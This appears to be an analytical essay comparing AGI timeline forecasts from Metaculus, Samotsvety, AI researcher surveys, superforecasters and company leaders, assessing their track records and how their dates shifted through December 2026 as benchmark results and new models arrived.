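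Samotsvety's date of 2041 is about nine years later than the Metaculus median of December 2024, but nearly all of that gap comes from when the forecasts were made. The strong median on Metaculus was 2040 at the end of October 2022 and 2041 in February 2023, on either side of Samotsvety's meeting. Epoch AI recorded a 29% chance by 2030 for Metaculus on 11 October 2022, close to Samotsvety's 31%. The Metaculus median then fell sharply around the release of GPT-4, and there is no later Samotsvety forecast to compare it with.

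This can't explain the researchers' gap, because they answered in autumn 2023, when the strong median was probably already about 2031. In 2022, the researchers' forecast of 2060 for HLMI was close to the Metaculus median of mid-2057 for strong AGI. A year or so later, the researchers had brought their forecast forward by 13 years and Metaculus users had brought theirs forward by about 26, so Metaculus users reacted about twice as strongly to the same news.

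Self-selection alone probably doesn't explain Metaculus's early dates. People who find AGI plausible are more likely to answer a question about it, but that should have made the median early in mid-2022 too, and it wasn't. Self-selection could still have grown over time. Epoch AI counted 314 forecasters in October 2022, and by December 2024 there were more than four times as many. The newcomers may have joined because ChatGPT had impressed them, and the community prediction gives recent forecasts most of the weight. Without a record of who joined and why, it's impossible to tell whether the median moved because existing forecasters changed their minds or because new ones joined.

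The tournament's experts and superforecasters are easier to compare, since they answered the same question by the same deadline. The experts' median was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Technical knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the nine AI specialists among the experts also had a median of 2046, although nine people are too few to be sure. Other experts studied existential risk, and people have more reason to choose that field if they already think advanced AI is near.

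Samotsvety acknowledged that its participating members might be those most interested in AI. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that they had also thought about the question for longer and had more technical expertise than the tournament's superforecasters. People interested in a subject tend to be both more knowledgeable and more biased about it, so their earlier dates are weak evidence either way.

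Company leaders have a reason to name early dates, which can attract investors and staff. Amodei was aware of how this looks, and said Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly to avoid "talking your book". But leaders also see their companies' models before the public does, which should help their forecasts of the next year or two much more than their forecasts of 2030.

Legg's case fits neither explanation well. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI* notes that he published his forecast at the end of 2011, more than two years before Google bought DeepMind, and EDRM dates it a decade earlier still. He can't have chosen 2028 to promote a Google product or because he had seen an unreleased chatbot. More likely, people who already expect AGI soon are the ones who start companies to build it. Baidu's chief executive also had AI to sell but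 gave a later date, so commercial interest doesn't determine which date a company leader gives.

Henshall describes a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock of 82,361 forecasts, mostly about political events, made by 284 experts. The forecasts were often no better than chance, and the more famous experts tended to do worse.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus is the only one of these groups with a measured record on a large set of AI questions. It analysed its forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions and found that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and random probabilities would have averaged 0.33.

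A well-calibrated forecaster who said 29% or 71% on every question would expect a Brier score of about 0.206 (0.29 × 0.71), close to the community prediction's 0.207. So the community prediction was informative but far from certain. It had scored 0.108 on all the questions that resolved in 2021. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most, which would account for some of the difference. The 0.207 is also consistent with good calibration. In a simulation of 64 questions as uncertain as these, perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time.

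The AGI questions ask for a date, so the record on numerical and date questions is more relevant. On 88 of these, the community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range. This score is the Brier score averaged over every possible cut-off ("will it happen by 2025?", "by 2026?" and so on). Metaculus calculated that luck alone would produce an advantage this large less than 0.1% of the time. However, in a reply to a reader, it acknowledged that the community prediction had been overconfident on the continuous questions where it did worst. If the AGI forecasts are also overconfident, their interquartile ranges are too narrow.

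It is less clear whether the forecasts lean early or late. Some of the tournament's forecasters wanted to defer to Metaculus because of its record, while others cited an analysis that found it too optimistic about technology. AI researchers have sometimes expected progress later than it came. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that in 2023 researchers didn't expect AI to manage simple Python programming until 2025, though it could probably already do so.

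In early 2023, Epoch AI's staff rated how much they trusted five forecasts based on judgement. On average they gave Samotsvety 40% of the weight, Metaculus 23% and the 2022 researcher survey 8%. Those weights are opinions, and most of Samotsvety's record comes from questions that resolve within 12 months. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told Henshall that superforecasters had proved reasonably accurate up to about two years ahead, but that nobody knew whether this accuracy extended to questions like AGI.

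Metaculus's record is similarly limited. The site opened in 2015, so no question that had resolved by 2024 could test a forecast made more than nine years ahead. Its resolved date questions also overrepresent events that came early, because questions about delayed events are still open. Metaculus cautioned that a good score across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

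## How the 2024 forecasts have fared, January 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. According to Epoch AI, o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real problems in Python software, from 55% to 71.7%. It also raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, from 2% to 24%. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who didn't know whether o3 was AGI but thought people could credibly call it "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others.

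The strong median fell by 21 months, from 1 January 2032 on 22 December 2024 to 4 April 2030 in Metaculus' copy of 22 February 2025. o3 probably contributed, but the December figure already included two days of reactions to it, and in January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, another strong reasoning model. The 62 people who joined the question between those dates could also have moved the median on their own, because the weighting formula would give them about 56% of the weight if no existing forecaster updated.

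### The medians after o3

| Recorded | Weak median (interquartile range) | Strong median (interquartile range) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 February 2025 | none given | 4 April 2030 (10 October 2026 to 18 April 2038) | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | the page for Anthony's question |
| 26 February 2026 | none given | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
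| 15 March 2026 | none given | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July or 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | none given | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

(Longterm Wiki is a reference site that keeps copies of the pages it cites. The copy with two dates is probably from July, because by late October its lower quartile for weak AGI would have been in the past.)

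Between February and October 2025, the strong median moved later by more than three years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives one forecaster's reasons for a similar change. They concern the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But the forecaster had thought that much more reinforcement learning might push it to eight hours by then, and it hadn't. The speed-up could also have been a one-off jump from o3.

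The forecaster therefore cut the probability that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. With a doubling time of 170 days, models would take about four years to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days. Metaculus users may have had other reasons, but the example shows that forecast dates can move later even after a year of good progress, if people had expected more.

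In 2026, by contrast, the surprises came from faster progress than expected. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made predictions for the year in January, and by early March the one about METR's time horizon already looked too conservative. Between 26 February and 15 March, the strong median moved seven months earlier. The timing fits, but it doesn't establish the cause.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also moved its dates earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them only slightly, after adding estimates from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. The November change was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.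 From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Metaculus users list the November update among the key factors on the strong question's page, along with the reliability of agents on tasks of more than 50 steps, a possible collapse in AI funding, and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid. But the median was already at November 2030 in the copy with two dates, so the update can explain at most the seven months the median has moved since.

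The strong median is now eleven days later than it was in February 2025. The time left until that date has fallen from 5.1 years to 3.4 because almost two years have passed.

The median forecast for weak AGI also moved later over the same period. It was 14 October 2026 in a Metaculus copy dated both 30 December 2024 and 2 March 2025. It was October 2027 in October 2025 and early 2028 in early 2026, before moving earlier, to September 2027. In March 2026 Mollick pointed out that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT's release more than three years earlier, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

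The old inconsistency between the Metaculus questions has shrunk from more than two years to ten months. In the copy with two dates, forecasters expected superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI, but strong AGI 38 months after weak AGI.

### Which of the weak tests AI has passed

In a post of 14 February 2026, summarised by Blockchain.News (2026), Mollick counted three of the four tests for weak AGI as passed. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. However, the question requires a single system to pass all four tests, and Mollick credited a different system with each.

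The individual claims vary in strength:

- The Turing test is the least doubtful, because the Loebner silver medal required only text conversation. In a comparison of proposed AGI tests with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.
- GPT-3 is a poor choice for the Winograd schemas. Even GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus fell slightly short on Winogrande, so GPT-3 could have passed only on an easier set. A current model would very probably pass.
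- GPT-4's SAT score was high enough, but nobody has shown that the model met the limit on SAT exams in its training data.

*Montezuma's Revenge* has long been the main reason to doubt an early resolution. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which opened when the weak median was 18 October 2025, one trader bet against because of the game and the unified-system rule. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* described the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and DeepMind's Atari player Agent57 came out, and blamed the game for keeping it open. But it also reported that Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a computer through its screen, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours in video games.

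GPT-6 Astra attempted *Montezuma's Revenge* in September 2026, but it is doubtful whether the attempt satisfies the rules. The model must learn from the screen, and outside help could break that rule, for instance if another program read the positions of objects from the game's memory and passed them to the model. It is also unclear what counts as learning, since a language model may already have read a walkthrough of a game released in 1984.

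Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the set-up. The benchmark requires an agent to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Astra therefore seems well able to learn a new game, and the dispute is more about the test conditions.

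The weak question does not appear to have resolved. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed it as pending on 4 September, and the latest copy of the Metaculus page shows it open. The median forecast in December 2024 was 11 December 2026. If the question is still open on that date, that wouldn't prove the forecast too early, because Metaculus can backdate the resolution. If a committee eventually accepted the September run, the resolution date would be about three months before the median. The January 2026 median that The Decoder reported in 2023 is less likely to be that close.

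### The strong tests and robotics

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A credible statement from a developer can settle the strong AGI question only if it confirms that the system meets the criteria. AGI Society noted that neither man named a definition or a test.

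The model car is still the clearest obstacle. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither is close to assembling a 1:8 Ferrari from printed instructions, which takes many small, precise steps in the right order. But one successful demonstration is enough, and the developers may choose the hardware, so a system could pass long before it was reliable enough to sell.

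The December 2024 forecast gave strong AGI a 25% chance by July 2027, so the question still being open in December 2026 is no evidence against that forecast. The February 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance by an earlier date, 10 October 2026. The question had not resolved by then, an outcome to which the forecast implied a 75% chance.

### Scoring the forecasters on nearer questions

Both AGI questions are still open, so forecasts with nearer dates offer the best available check. Epoch AI analysed a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, in which 421 people forecast AI's results for the end of 2025. Most came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, making them far more bullish than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey.

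| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

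The median forecast was nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The revenue forecast was wrong by almost half, and the survey's out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the error. Epoch AI also found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Accuracy over one year is therefore a poor guide to whose AGI date to trust. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter for AGI.

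In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of events with his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, experts, the public and company leaders. Many of these forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and which Todd joined in August 2025. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less.

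Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's, and it reached 94% by September. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the same date, and AI reached 53% a year before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. Todd and most other forecasters were right that there would be no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

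But "almost everyone" is too strong. AI Digest's respondents correctly forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Months after they made that forecast, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and didn't compute an overall accuracy score for each group.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, slightly later than in the 2023 survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI presented a proposed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness. AGI Society reports that, according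 to OpenAI, an unreleased model generated the proof and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Todd, who thinks AI seems to have solved the problem, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the solution holds, the surveyed researchers were about 28 years too late on mathematics and may well be too late on HLMI, unless mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the answers.

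The superforecasters from the 2022 tournament fared badly too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's resolved questions. All groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored significantly higher than forecasters anticipated on MMLU and on a mathematics benchmark.

Company leaders come out best in Todd's comparison. He thought they were only a little too optimistic, and that things they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger grades them more harshly, marking four of five settled predictions as missed. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. But the site selects the "loudest" predictions, and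 bold claims with near dates are the first to fail. Todd's rule also allows for predictions to take up to three times as long as stated, so AGI predicted in five years could take as many as 15.

### The dates people give now

The newest large survey of experts still gives much later dates for AGI than Metaculus. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that LEAP's members gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The members forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

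The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% later, when the conditional chance is 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the published points puts that at about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. On a different question in the 2022 tournament, their date was 14 years later than the experts'.

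These respondents were also too cautious about the near future. Experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Shane Legg is more confident than he was in 2023. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg (2026). Demis Hassabis had implied 2030 in early 2024. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years (The Free Press Journal, 2026), or between late 2028 and late 2029. That range is slightly earlier than the Metaculus median for a system that can also assemble a model car.
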